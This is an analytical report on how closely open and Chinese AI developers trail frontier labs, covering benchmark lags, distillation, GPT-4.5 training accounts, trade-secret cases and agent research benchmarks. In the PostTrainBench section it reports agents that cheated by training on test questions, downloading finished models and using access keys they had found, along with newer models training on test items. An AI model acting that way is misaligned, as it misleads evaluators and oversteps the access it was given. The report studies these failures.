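| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

### Different tests for different eras

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) object to measuring every model with one fixed set of tests, because a test separates models only while it is hard for them. On CAISI's school mathematics problems, V4-Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, which would suggest hardly any gap.

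Cloutier and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, divide language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents, and choose separate tests for each. In their account, one laboratory makes a discovery and pulls ahead, then the others work out what it did and catch up. They conclude that in each new era, open models have taken half as long as in the previous one to match the era's first closed model.

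With three eras, the analysts can make only two comparisons, and they chose the eras, models and tests themselves. Their measure is also narrower than Epoch AI's because it covers only the time open models take to match the first closed model of each era. By then, closed developers have usually released something better, so open models could match each breakthrough sooner and still be as far behind the newest model. The idea of cycles does help explain why the gap varies so much. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, but the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

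### How fast matching gets cheaper

A lag in months does not show how much computing power the trailing developer needed to catch up. The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, estimates that the computing power needed to train a model that matches an existing one falls 16- to 60-fold each year. That is much faster than the roughly threefold yearly fall that Epoch AI's researchers measured for 2012 to 2023.

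The two estimates probably differ mostly because they measure different things. The threefold figure comes from how well models predict text, which mainly reflects pretraining. Comparing finished models by their test scores also captures gains from post-training, better data and distillation, as well as any tuning to the tests. The result of such a comparison depends heavily on which models are chosen, as a rough calculation from Epoch AI's estimates shows. The first three pairs had similar ECI scores, and CAISI judged the last pair similar.

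| Earlier model | Later model that matched it | Time between them | Fall in compute | Implied yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | Google's Gemma 2 27B | 12 months | 10-fold | 9-fold |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V3 | 6 months | 8-fold | 55-fold |
| Grok 4 | Kimi K2.5 | 7 months | 86-fold | About 3,000-fold |
| GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9 months | 7-fold | 15-fold |

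The figure of 3,000 is not credible. Epoch AI labels its compute estimate for Grok 4 speculative, and xAI may have used far more compute than it needed to reach that score. If so, the comparison reflects xAI's inefficiency as much as anyone's progress. Converting a gap of a few months into a yearly rate magnifies such errors. The totals for the followers also leave out the compute behind any model whose outputs they trained on.

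Running a model of a given ability also gets cheaper. Epoch AI has found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up to the performance of frontier models within a year.

### Why the lag is not a measure of know-how

The lag depends on more than know-how. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro with about a seventh of the compute that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-5. If more chips would have let DeepSeek catch up sooner, some of its eight-month lag comes from a shortage of hardware and money, and the know-how gap is smaller than eight months. DeepSeek may even use its chips more efficiently than OpenAI does.

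Release dates also distort the measured lag. A laboratory that keeps a finished model private for three months appears three months less advanced than it is. The measured lag would therefore shrink if closed developers became more cautious about releasing models, even if outsiders had learned nothing. Delays by open developers make the lag look longer.

Tuning to public tests makes followers look closer than they are, as V4-Pro's two different lags suggest. Raising a test score takes different skills from building a generally capable model. Distillation also brings followers closer, and the size of its effect is more disputed than that of any other factor.

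### Distillation

To distil a rival's model, a team writes many prompts, collects the model's answers, discards the bad ones, and trains its own model to produce similar answers. A developer distilling its own model can also copy the probabilities that model gives to every possible next token, but an outsider who pays for access usually sees only the text.

A closed model's output is most useful for distillation when it includes the model's reasoning, so closed developers typically hide the reasoning. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists ways around this. A customer can ask the model to write out its steps for a hard problem, to criticise and improve someone else's reasoning, or to grade an answer and explain the grade. Another method trains a separate program to tell the weaker model's answers from the closed model's, and rewards the weaker model when the program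 mistakes its answers for the closed model's. The Forum points out that honest customers also make such requests, which makes distillation hard to detect.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all members of the Forum, reported in early 2026 that they had caught Chinese companies distilling their models. Toner (2026) summarises the allegations in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. In the most detailed report, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions with its models. Anthropic itself decided which interactions counted as distillation, and it competes with the companies it accused.

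Those 16 million interactions are about 17 times the number of worked examples Ai2 used to post-train OLMo 2. If each produced 2,000 tokens (an assumption, since the testimony gives no lengths), they would total 32 billion tokens, a thousandth of the text DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro. Distillation on this scale could supply a large part of a company's post-training data but could not replace pretraining.

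Toner, who leads a research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, has a similar view. She says that distillation lets a company speed up or skip some stages of development but cannot copy a whole model. She thinks the public evidence does not show how much distillation has helped Chinese developers, and that it is unlikely to be the main reason they are so close behind. Other reasons she gives include their own innovation, employees who change jobs, and theft.

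UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Moonshot AI's newest model well below the latest closed models at writing exploits. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling American models, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the results of these government hacking tests fit the accusation. If closed models refuse to write exploits, a model that learned from their answers should be weak at writing them.

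GLM-5.2 does not fit that explanation. CAISI put it four months behind on hacking and six months behind overall, so it was closest in the area where distillation should help least. The Kimi K3 estimate rests on a single benchmark. Neither result shows how much distillation contributes.

If distillation explains much of why open-weight models are so close behind closed ones, outsiders have learned less than the short lag suggests. They would have the outputs of a good post-training recipe without knowing how to design one. They would also depend on the leaders, because nobody can distil a model before its developer releases it. The lag alone isn't enough to tell whether this is happening, because a team that works out the leaders' methods independently also needs several months after each release.

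### A steady lag behind a faster frontier

The estimates show no consistent trend. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag grew by a month between its two studies, while AISI's estimate of the lag on hacking shrank by two or three months. Estimates made with different methods vary by at least this much, so the safest reading is that the lag has stayed at several months.

The frontier has sped up. In Epoch AI's data, the best score rose by about 17 points in the 21 months from GPT-4 to OpenAI's o1, and by about the same amount in the next 16 months. If open-weight models still trail by four months, they must be improving faster too, but they are also further behind in capability, because four months now bring more progress than they did in 2023.

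The lag is still under a year but has not fallen towards zero. It should have neared zero, at least among developers with plenty of chips, if the know-how barrier had collapsed, and stretched to a year or more if the barrier had grown sharply. Followers have kept pace, and Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because closed ones keep making new tasks possible.

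## Insider accounts, hiring and trade-secret cases

Test scores measure how closely open developers follow the leaders, but not which skills the leaders have and others lack. People inside the leading laboratories can better describe those skills, but rarely do so in public. In April 2025 OpenAI released an unusually technical recording about GPT-4.5, in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, questioned three people who built the model. Alex Paino led the machine-learning side of pretraining, Amin Tootoonchian was the chief system architect, and Daniel Selsam worked on learning more from the same data.

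### How OpenAI trained GPT-4.5

OpenAI wanted GPT-4.5 to be a tenfold step up from GPT-4. By the company's convention, a whole version number means a hundredfold increase in scale, and half a number means tenfold. The project began about two years before the release, when OpenAI knew that a large new cluster was coming. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes with quotations from the recording, dates the start of preparations to a year before the training run. The team did several very large trial runs, starting from GPT-4's configuration, which it trusted. It added new features one at a time and checked that each one kept its benefit as the trials grew. Hugging Face recommends the same kind of derisking, but few companies could afford it at this scale.

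OpenAI could not reuse GPT-4's training software unchanged for GPT-4.5. No single cluster had enough accelerators, so the team spread the run over several and changed how it managed the training state. *Behind GPT-4.5* (Hamamoto, 2026), an AI-assisted summary of the recording, reports that going from 10,000 accelerators to 100,000 makes failures ten times as frequent. Tootoonchian added that OpenAI sees kinds of failure that the hardware's makers have never seen. A customer therefore can't buy experience with those failures from the manufacturer.

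He also said that failures are most frequent early in a new hardware generation and drop considerably once engineers understand the hardware. This makes it more likely that Meta's high failure rate at 100,000 accelerators was partly due to the cluster being new.

The team started the run with known, unsolved problems. Early estimates of how long it would take went as high as two years, then fell as engineers fixed faults and sped up the code. Tootoonchian thought the staff could barely keep the system running, and that the next tenfold increase would need fault tolerance designed together with the model. Meta and Google have since published designs of that kind, so outsiders can now read about possible solutions to a problem OpenAI still faced in early 2025.

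### The summation fault

A recurring crash during the run shows both the value and the limits of experience. It happened about once in every hundred or thousand steps, rarely enough for a team to ignore, and engineers were also chasing several other errors with different symptoms. When they voted on the likely cause, the true one got the fewest votes.

The fault was in the summation function of PyTorch, the public software that most laboratories build their training code on. OpenAI mostly uses its own versions of such operations and uses PyTorch's only for minor cases. With certain data, the function took a rarely used path through its code and accessed memory incorrectly. An engineer found the faulty line by reading the code, and fixing it ended all the errors that had seemed separate.

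The experts intuitively ranked the correct explanation last. They found the fault because they refused to tolerate a rare crash and because someone examined code that nobody suspected. A newcomer can learn that habit from a sentence, but it is harder to keep when every investigation delays an expensive run. The fault was also in PyTorch, which any team can download, so a fix there would protect teams that never hear about it.

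Other parts of the job depend more on judgement. Tootoonchian compared interpreting a run's measurements to "reading tea leaves". When Altman asked how often something looked really bad but turned out to be fine, the answer was about half the time. A beginner who stopped the run at every such scare would therefore stop unnecessarily about half the time, but ignoring them all would mean missing the real problems. Meta's OPT engineers turned one such judgement into a rule. OpenAI has not published its training logs, so outsiders can't practise on them.

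Selsam expected future progress to come from many small improvements in data efficiency, of 10% or 20% each. Five improvements of 15% would together about double it. A leak of any one improvement would help a rival only a little, and the rival would have to test each one with its own data. Theft would therefore be less rewarding than in the forecasts by Aschenbrenner and Dean, where a short conversation or a few kilobytes could give away a decisive method.

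### Five to ten people

Altman also asked how many people it would take to build GPT-4 again. Paino thought five to ten. Altman contrasted this with an effort that took hundreds of people, nearly all of OpenAI. Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"* applies his remark to GPT-4, but the quotation in Deciphr AI's notes applies it to GPT-4.5. Hundreds is plausible for GPT-4, since LLMpeople's *GPT-4 Technical Report* page links 280 researchers to its report.

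Paino's evidence was GPT-4o, a model about as capable as GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained using much of what came out of the GPT-4.5 research. He said that "doing that run itself" took far fewer people. His five to ten people would therefore start with OpenAI's code, data and experimental results, and with their own memory of earlier runs. The fall from hundreds of people to ten also partly reflects a narrower job, because the 280 researchers include people who tested the model, studied its risks or prepared it for customers.

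Selsam gave a different reason why repetition is easier, calling the knowledge that something is possible "a huge cheat code". Outsiders have had this advantage since OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, so they haven't had to wonder whether a larger model would be worth the money.

Ten full-time staff at Marin and thirteen Arcee employees have since trained models with hundreds of billions of weights, so a team of Paino's size is no longer unusual outside the leading companies. Small teams could do this because other people had already built most of what they needed. OpenAI's team used its colleagues' work, while Marin and Arcee relied mostly on work published by people outside their organizations.

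A cleaner test would give experienced OpenAI staff a cluster and no access to OpenAI's code. Thinking Machines, which a former OpenAI executive founded, comes fairly close, and its first large model trailed the best closed ones. Experience without OpenAI's software and data was apparently enough to train a large model but not to catch up on the first attempt. The company also differed from OpenAI in chips, aims and time, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed to the gap.

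### What employers pay for

Meta offered AI researchers large sums in the summer of 2025, when it was rebuilding its AI research after Llama 4. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast in June that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that Altman was exaggerating and that Meta had made offers that large for only a few senior posts. Meta did hire several OpenAI researchers and made one of them, Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of its new laboratory. Some recruits left within weeks, including two who returned to OpenAI.

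A company with a large enough cluster would make offers like these even to people who knew no secrets. Suppose it spends $10 billion a year on computing for research. Someone whose choice of experiments makes that computing 1% more productive is worth $100 million a year. The same person might be worth $100,000 to a company with a $10 million budget. Pay can therefore rise with the size of clusters while the knowledge becomes more common, so these offers don't prove that a few people hold knowledge that money can't buy anywhere else.

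A long pay package hints that a company is buying a researcher's judgement more than their former employer's secrets. Judgement is useful for as long as the person stays, while a secret is worth most on the day it is revealed. The largest packages that newspapers reported from Meta ran for four years or more, which fits a purchase of judgement. This evidence is weak, because long packages are normal in the industry and keeping a researcher away from a rival is also valuable.

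The outcome of Meta's hiring spree also suggests that the missing knowledge was more judgement than secrets. Meta's next major model came about nine months later. If the missing knowledge had been a recipe that a few people could recite, the company should have been able to move faster.

In job adverts for pretraining posts, leading laboratories often ask for people who have already trained models on many accelerators. This shows that they would rather hire people with that experience than wait for someone to acquire it, but it doesn't show how long a good engineer would take to learn it on the job.

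People also carry know-how between American and Chinese companies. Wu Yonghui, a long-serving Google researcher, moved to ByteDance in early 2025 to lead research on its models. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist the same year. Such moves can transfer undocumented experience, and Toner counts them among the reasons Chinese developers are so close behind.

DeepSeek shows that a company can also develop this experience at home. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution examined the careers of researchers named on five DeepSeek papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. Colleagues who had may have taught them, but most of the team behind V3 and R1 can't have learned these skills in an American laboratory.

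### What Linwei Ding took

Trade-secret cases show what know-how a company will go to court to protect. The fullest public record concerns Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. He began copying confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left, he downloaded the files to his own computer. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files, later counted more than 1,000, and at trial presented evidence on more than 2,000 pages, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*.

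Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026) describes the stolen material as hardware designs and software for Google's AI data centres. Ding took technology for running a training cluster rather than the recipe for a model. The table's right-hand column gives a rough judgement of what a new company would have needed to use each part.

| What Ding took | What a new company would still need |
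|---|---|
| Detailed designs of Google's TPU chips | A manufacturer able to make the chips |
| Information on systems built from GPUs | A large supply of similar GPUs |
| Software that lets chips communicate and carry out tasks | Engineers to adapt it to other machines |
| Software that coordinates thousands of chips | A cluster of that size and people to run it |
| Designs of SmartNIC, Google's custom network hardware | A manufacturer, and servers designed to use it |

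Ding planned to use this material. While he still worked at Google, a young Chinese company, Rongshu, offered to make him chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded another company in China, Zhisuan, which proposed to develop systems for training large AI models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document that mentioned experience with Google's platform of ten thousand accelerators and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

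That sentence was a sales pitch, and it probably underestimated the work. Prosecutors showed what Ding intended to build, but no working platform is publicly known. He had little time to build one before the FBI arrested him in March 2024, about two months after he left Google. A person can be guilty of stealing a trade secret without ever managing to use it, so the conviction doesn't show whether Zhisuan could have used the 2,000 pages to build a training cluster.

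A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. The usual range was zero to six months, which Chhabria considered too low for a "systematic, brazen effort" to steal from Google. Ding must also pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution, as Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* reports.

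U.S. sentencing guidelines for theft depend heavily on the victim's loss, so the low range suggests that the court did not find a large loss. That loss does not measure how much the files could have helped a rival. In October, the American government considered the files important enough to impose sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

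The files were also losing value, because companies can now start with public software such as Megatron-LM or Meta's communication code to coordinate thousands of chips. Google's designs may still be better, but a thief would now gain less from software written for Google's machines.

### xAI's lawsuits

xAI went to court over departing staff, with less success. It first sued a former employee and then, in September 2025, OpenAI. It claimed that eight people had taken source code for its chatbot Grok and other confidential information when they left for OpenAI. They included an early engineer and a senior finance executive, and xAI said that two former employees had admitted taking secrets (Dagens' *Court throws out Musk’s trade secret case against OpenAI*).

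Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026 but allowed xAI to revise its complaint. She found no facts in the original complaint to suggest that OpenAI had encouraged the thefts, or that the former employees had used stolen secrets in their new jobs (Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*). The revised complaint focused on one engineer, Xuechen Li. Lin dismissed it on 15 June because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets. This dismissal was with prejudice, so xAI can't bring the same claims again, though such rulings can be appealed.

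The decision concerned OpenAI's conduct, so it did not settle whether Li or the others took anything. It also does not show that xAI's code would have been useless to OpenAI, though a large benefit is unlikely because OpenAI already had its own code, and code written for one company's cluster is hard to adapt to another's. The lawsuit is also doubtful evidence of how much xAI valued the code, because xAI's owner, Elon Musk, was in litigation with Altman in other courts at the same time, and OpenAI called the case harassment.

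Both cases depended on copied files, which leave evidence a company can use in court, whereas an engineer who remembers why a training run failed, or which of two worrying graphs to ignore, leaves none. California, where OpenAI and many of its rivals have their offices, generally does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. The human channels that most worried RAND's experts therefore include many lawful job changes that never reach a court, and these are most likely to spread the tacit knowledge that stolen files leave out.

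## Tests of AI agents on reproducing research and training models

An AI agent could supply some of this tacit knowledge without experienced staff changing jobs. Researchers have tested agents on reproducing papers that leave out details, training small models and answering research questions that have no published answer. They usually compare the agents' results with those of experienced people.

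### Recovering what a paper leaves out

Li and colleagues built PaperRepro, a system that reads a machine-learning paper and writes code to reproduce its results. They define a paper's tacit knowledge as the decisions an agent cannot settle from the paper alone but can settle with three more resources. Adapting Collins's categories, they match relational knowledge to the text and code of related papers, somatic knowledge to the results of running the agent's own code, and collective knowledge to a wide collection of implementations from the same field.

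By this definition, the amount of tacit knowledge in a paper depends on the agent, because a more capable agent can infer more from the same text. The definition also excludes any decision the agent couldn't settle even with all three resources, so the hardest know-how does not count as tacit.

PaperRepro starts by ranking the earlier papers that the target paper cites and keeping those whose code is most useful. It marks which components it can reuse, which it must adapt and which it must write from scratch, then assembles a first version. It runs this version, checks the results against those in the paper and repairs the code, repeating until the difference is small or the budget runs out. Finally, it adds advice from notes it made before the test, when it worked through 191 other papers three times. The notes recorded patterns that recurred across similar papers and improved its results.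 On one task, the early notes were engineering rules, such as keeping data on the same device, and the later ones covered training tricks and design principles.

Li and colleagues tested PaperRepro on 40 recent papers covering ten tasks in recommender systems, time series and graphs. They measured the gap between the agent's result and the official code's result as a share of the better one, so if the official code scores 0.80 and the agent's code scores 0.72, the gap is 10%. PaperRepro's average gap was 10.04%, compared with 34.7% for the best earlier system running on the same model, Claude Opus 4.5. Its gap was larger on some tasks, such as 25% on detecting anomalies in time series.

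The team then removed one part of the system at a time and measured the gap again in two of the three fields.

| Part removed | Gap, recommender systems | Gap, time series |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| Code from related papers | 21.8% | 25.4% |
| Notes from practice on other papers | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Choosing which related papers to use | 44.3% | 47.7% |
| Running the code and correcting it | 49.6% | 52.3% |

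Running the code matters most, but some of this effect may come from ordinary debugging, because a program that never runs counts as a 100% gap. If working programs had a gap of 10%, a 44% crash rate would be enough to raise the average to about 50%.

The practice notes are more relevant to the know-how barrier, because notes written by a smaller model also improved the results of larger models. The system had turned experience into text that another agent could use, which suggests that much of what Li and colleagues call collective knowledge can be written down.

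None of the 40 papers was about training a language model. PaperRepro also had a published score to aim for and public code from closely related work. A team training a frontier model can't download its closest rivals' code, and it finds out whether its result matches theirs only after paying for the training run.

### Faster training code and better small models

Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and tells it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code run 4 times as fast.

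Anthropic warns that these are not real-world training speed-ups, because they depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. It also does not say how far a person could get in a week, so there is no human result to compare with the figure of 52. The rise over a year is still informative because every model started from the same task. Upstage did similar work on its training software, but saw the first slowdown only when running on 60 servers. According to Prime Intellect, which managed Arcee's cluster, Anthropic's test runs on a single machine without accelerators.

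Post-training involves more choices. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave each agent ten hours on one H100 accelerator to improve a small base model's score on one test. The agents had internet access but no starter code, training data or recommended settings. The benchmark pairs four models of up to 4 billion weights with seven tests. Tests on which the developers' own post-training helped least count more toward the average. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the versions their developers had post-trained.

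The gain over the base models is smaller than it looks, because those models scored 18.1% without any training when Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompts. On narrow targets, agents sometimes beat the models' developers. One agent raised Google's Gemma 3 model to 89% on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's own version, which also had to perform well on many other tasks.

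Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a finished model instead of training one, or using access keys they had found to generate data. When Rank and colleagues caught an agent cheating, they gave that run the base model's score.

In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 1,338 PostTrainBench runs to find out what held the agents back. The agents handled the engineering reliably but almost never reconsidered their approach. Claude Code usually trained all the model's weights on worked examples, while OpenAI's Codex usually trained only a small part of the model, whatever the task. Only 74 of 3,557 pairs of consecutive training runs (2.1%) differed in training method, data source or order of stages.

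Lim and colleagues then tested whether experience could help by giving Claude Opus 4.6 a journal of its experiments, a library of advice drawn from public training software, and a second agent that diagnosed each trained model. On three tests, Opus 4.6 alone closed 48.6% of the gap between the base model and the developer's post-trained version. With all three aids, it closed 75.1%. Removing only the library reduced this to 66.6%, and removing only the second agent reduced it to 56.8%. As with PaperRepro, feedback on the agent's own results mattered more than written advice.

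The agent followed all 22 of the second agent's suggestions about details, such as settings and output formats, but none of the 21 that would have changed its approach. It could carry out a different plan when told to, since a single human instruction to switch approach midway raised the score by up to 17.44 points compared with letting the agent continue from the same point. This experiment used only a 1.7-billion-weight model, with three runs per setting. Lim and colleagues avoided newer Claude models because those models' results varied too much or the models trained on test questions.

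Sticking to one approach could be expensive in a large run, as Arcee found when small adjustments failed to stop its experts from collapsing.

### A team of agents matches an official model

In a newer experiment with a much better result, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Athanor*) gave four Claude Opus 5.5 agents eight accelerators each and let them work together for 104 hours on one base model, Qwen3-4B-Base. The agents could share results and trained models but could not call a stronger model for help, and people gave them no research advice. The campaign cost about $12,000.

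| | Base model | Agents' model | Alibaba's own version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six tests whose results the agents could see | 15.9 | 67.3 | 66.5 |
| A second set of tests that they did not know about | 9.2 | 48.2 | 47.9 |

The agents' model matched Alibaba's but did not clearly beat it. Under the evaluation settings that Zhou and colleagues used during the campaign, the agents' model scored slightly lower, with 66.1 against 66.4 for Alibaba's. The second set of tests makes it unlikely that the agents had merely tuned their model to the questions they could see.

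These results do not show that agents went from 23% to parity in seven months. The campaign used about 3,300 accelerator-hours, more than 300 times the PostTrainBench allowance, and Opus 5.5 is a much newer model. Zhou and colleagues also supplied software that queued and recovered the jobs, data with the test questions removed, and starter code for several kinds of training. In effect, they gave the agents much of the engineering know-how a new team would need and tested whether they could do the rest.

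The agents chained together known methods: training on worked examples, reinforcement learning, averaging the weights of one another's models, and training on the outputs of the team's earlier models. One agent made a useful change to the reinforcement learning. But within the first hour, all four had started from the same public collection of reasoning examples, and they dropped the few alternatives they tried later. They checked the data's format, length and difficulty, but rarely checked whether its answers were correct.

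Stronger models had written much of that public data, so the agents benefited indirectly from distillation. Alibaba had also released its version in July 2025, more than a year before the experiment. The result is therefore good evidence that agents can help outsiders reach a fixed target in post-training, but weaker evidence about the current frontier, where developers build private environments for reinforcement learning and train models hundreds of times larger.

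### Speedruns

Pretraining is harder to test because a full run is expensive, so researchers use a miniature version. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, people try to train a model of 124 million weights to a fixed level of error as quickly as possible on eight H100 accelerators. METR (2026) reviewed the contest's history and found that 36 contributors had cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes in 77 steps between May 2024 and March 2026. Four of the later records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR judged none of the four ideas deep, though one agent discovered that a setting in the software had had no effect for months.

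The speedrun is a small-scale contest, but some of its results carry over to large models. The Muon optimiser, which Moonshot AI used for Kimi K2 and Arcee later adopted, came from the speedrun.

Several groups have since let agents compete for days at a time. METR measured training time, while Prime Intellect used a related contest with a fixed model and data, and counted the training steps needed to reach the target error.

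| Test | Budget | Human result | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, July 2026 | Up to about $10,000 per run | 1% faster for each $2,500 | Better value than people for the first $3,000 at most |
| Prime Intellect, May 2026 | 14,000 accelerator-hours, with internet access | 2,990 steps | 2,930 steps |
| Prime Intellect, August 2026 | Eight accelerators for up to about eight days, no internet access | 2,600 steps, a record claim | 2,726 steps |
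| Intology, as reported by Prime Intellect | Eight accelerators for 2.7 days, no internet access | Five months of human progress | Under 10% of that progress |

METR (2026) asked two regular contributors how long an improvement takes, and estimated from their answers that each 1% takes a person about 16 hours, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. It calls the budget at which people become better value than an agent the agent's expenditure horizon. The best agent's horizon was $3,000, which would have paid for an improvement of about 1.2% from human work. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made no real progress. Their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements.

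In most of METR's runs, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost. METR thinks its setup wasted some of that money, but the figure supports the idea that agents make up for a shortage of know-how but increase the need for chips.

The agents in Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) ran about 10,000 experiments in two weeks. They beat the human record with the help of ideas people were posting at the time and about 100 human interventions, most of them progress checks. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, the agents could not improve on the baseline.

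In *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Prime Intellect compared 18 models over 153 runs without internet access. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap between the 3,290-step starting point and the claimed human record, while GPT-5.5 closed 8%. Each model's best result comes from its most promising run and is not typical. Prime Intellect again found no fundamentally new method, and most models came up with the same ideas.

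The stronger models were better at judging which experimental results to believe. Prime Intellect had given the agents a slightly wrong estimate of how much the error varies by chance. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agents measured the variation themselves, and these runs tended to rank higher. The stronger models also repeated borderline experiments and revisited rejected ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful method because of its own programming mistakes.

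This is close to the skill Hugging Face describes in its rule about testing every change. A new team could now get some of that skill from an agent, at least for experiments that finish quickly. The models may have learned some of the winning methods from their training data, which includes public discussions of optimisers.

Agents are useful in large part because they can run many experiments. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, had agents run 700 experiments in two days, or about one every four minutes. METR notes that the same approach sped up nanochat, Karpathy's small public program for training a chatbot, but gives no human baseline.

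### Open research questions

In a speedrun, the agent knows exactly what to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without such a target in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tables receives data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model usage, and access to rented accelerators. The original authors then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

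They rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had done all the engineering, including literature reviews, hundreds of experiments and repairs to faulty machines. Nine of the 11 colleagues who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

The agents' failures were in judgement. They started with sensible ideas but tested them on small or invented datasets and dropped them too soon. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. The agents also exceeded the conference's page limit. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software,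 and saw nearly all the same problems.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders, who had already chosen their own approach, knew that an agent had written them. A more serious limit on what the test shows about the know-how barrier is that much training work does not require original research. A team copying last year's recipe doesn't need a new idea worthy of a conference, but it does need to recognise when a line of experiments has failed and when a negative result is too weak to trust, both of which the agents in this test did badly.

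Agents did far better on an open problem when people supplied a way to score the answers. Anthropic asked Claude agents to find ways for a weaker model to supervise the training of a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, with about $18,000 in computing costs. People had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

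Anthropic has also tested judgement more directly, using 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. A Claude model judged whether another model proposed a better next step than the researcher had. Mythos Preview won 64% of these comparisons, up from 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 five months earlier. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20%. The results suggest that an agent can give a useful second opinion, but that following its advice every time would make a good researcher's decisions worse.

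### The price of a mistake

Agents do best when they can try something, look at the result and correct it. The cost of each attempt depends on the size of the machine. In one PostTrainBench run, Claude Opus 4.5 started training on 203,000 examples without checking whether it had enough time. A time limit stopped the job after five hours and 43 minutes, when it was 38% complete. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples and went on to raise the model's score on a coding test from zero to 37%.

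At $3 per accelerator-hour, the hours lost in that attempt cost about $17 on one accelerator and would cost about $170,000 on 10,000. On a large cluster, an experienced engineer is valuable mostly for avoiding such attempts. Prime Intellect's 10,000 experiments took 14,000 accelerator-hours, but pretraining DeepSeek-V3 once took 190 times as many. An agent could therefore choose an optimiser for a tiny model by trial and error, but could not choose one for V3 by training V3 repeatedly.

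METR makes the same point about its own method, noting that researchers may not see the effect of a change to a frontier model until they have spent millions of dollars on computing. People face these costs too, which is why OpenAI spent so long on trial runs before GPT-4.5. Agents can also do trial runs, and probably more of them. But the trial runs still have to predict what happens at full size, and Arcee's did not show that its model's experts would collapse.

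None of these tests gave an agent a large cluster. Li and colleagues had the most hardware, 64 accelerators, and used it for small models. The closest public example is an incident at Anthropic, where a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a short description of the problem. Claude changed one setting at a time in the running jobs, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days.

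The incident shows that an agent can diagnose a real fault in a frontier company's systems, but it was not a controlled test, and Anthropic chose which case to publish. Tens of thousands of separate jobs are easier to investigate than one job on tens of thousands of accelerators, because an agent can experiment on a single job while the others wait. In a synchronous run, every test of a new setting may stop the whole cluster.

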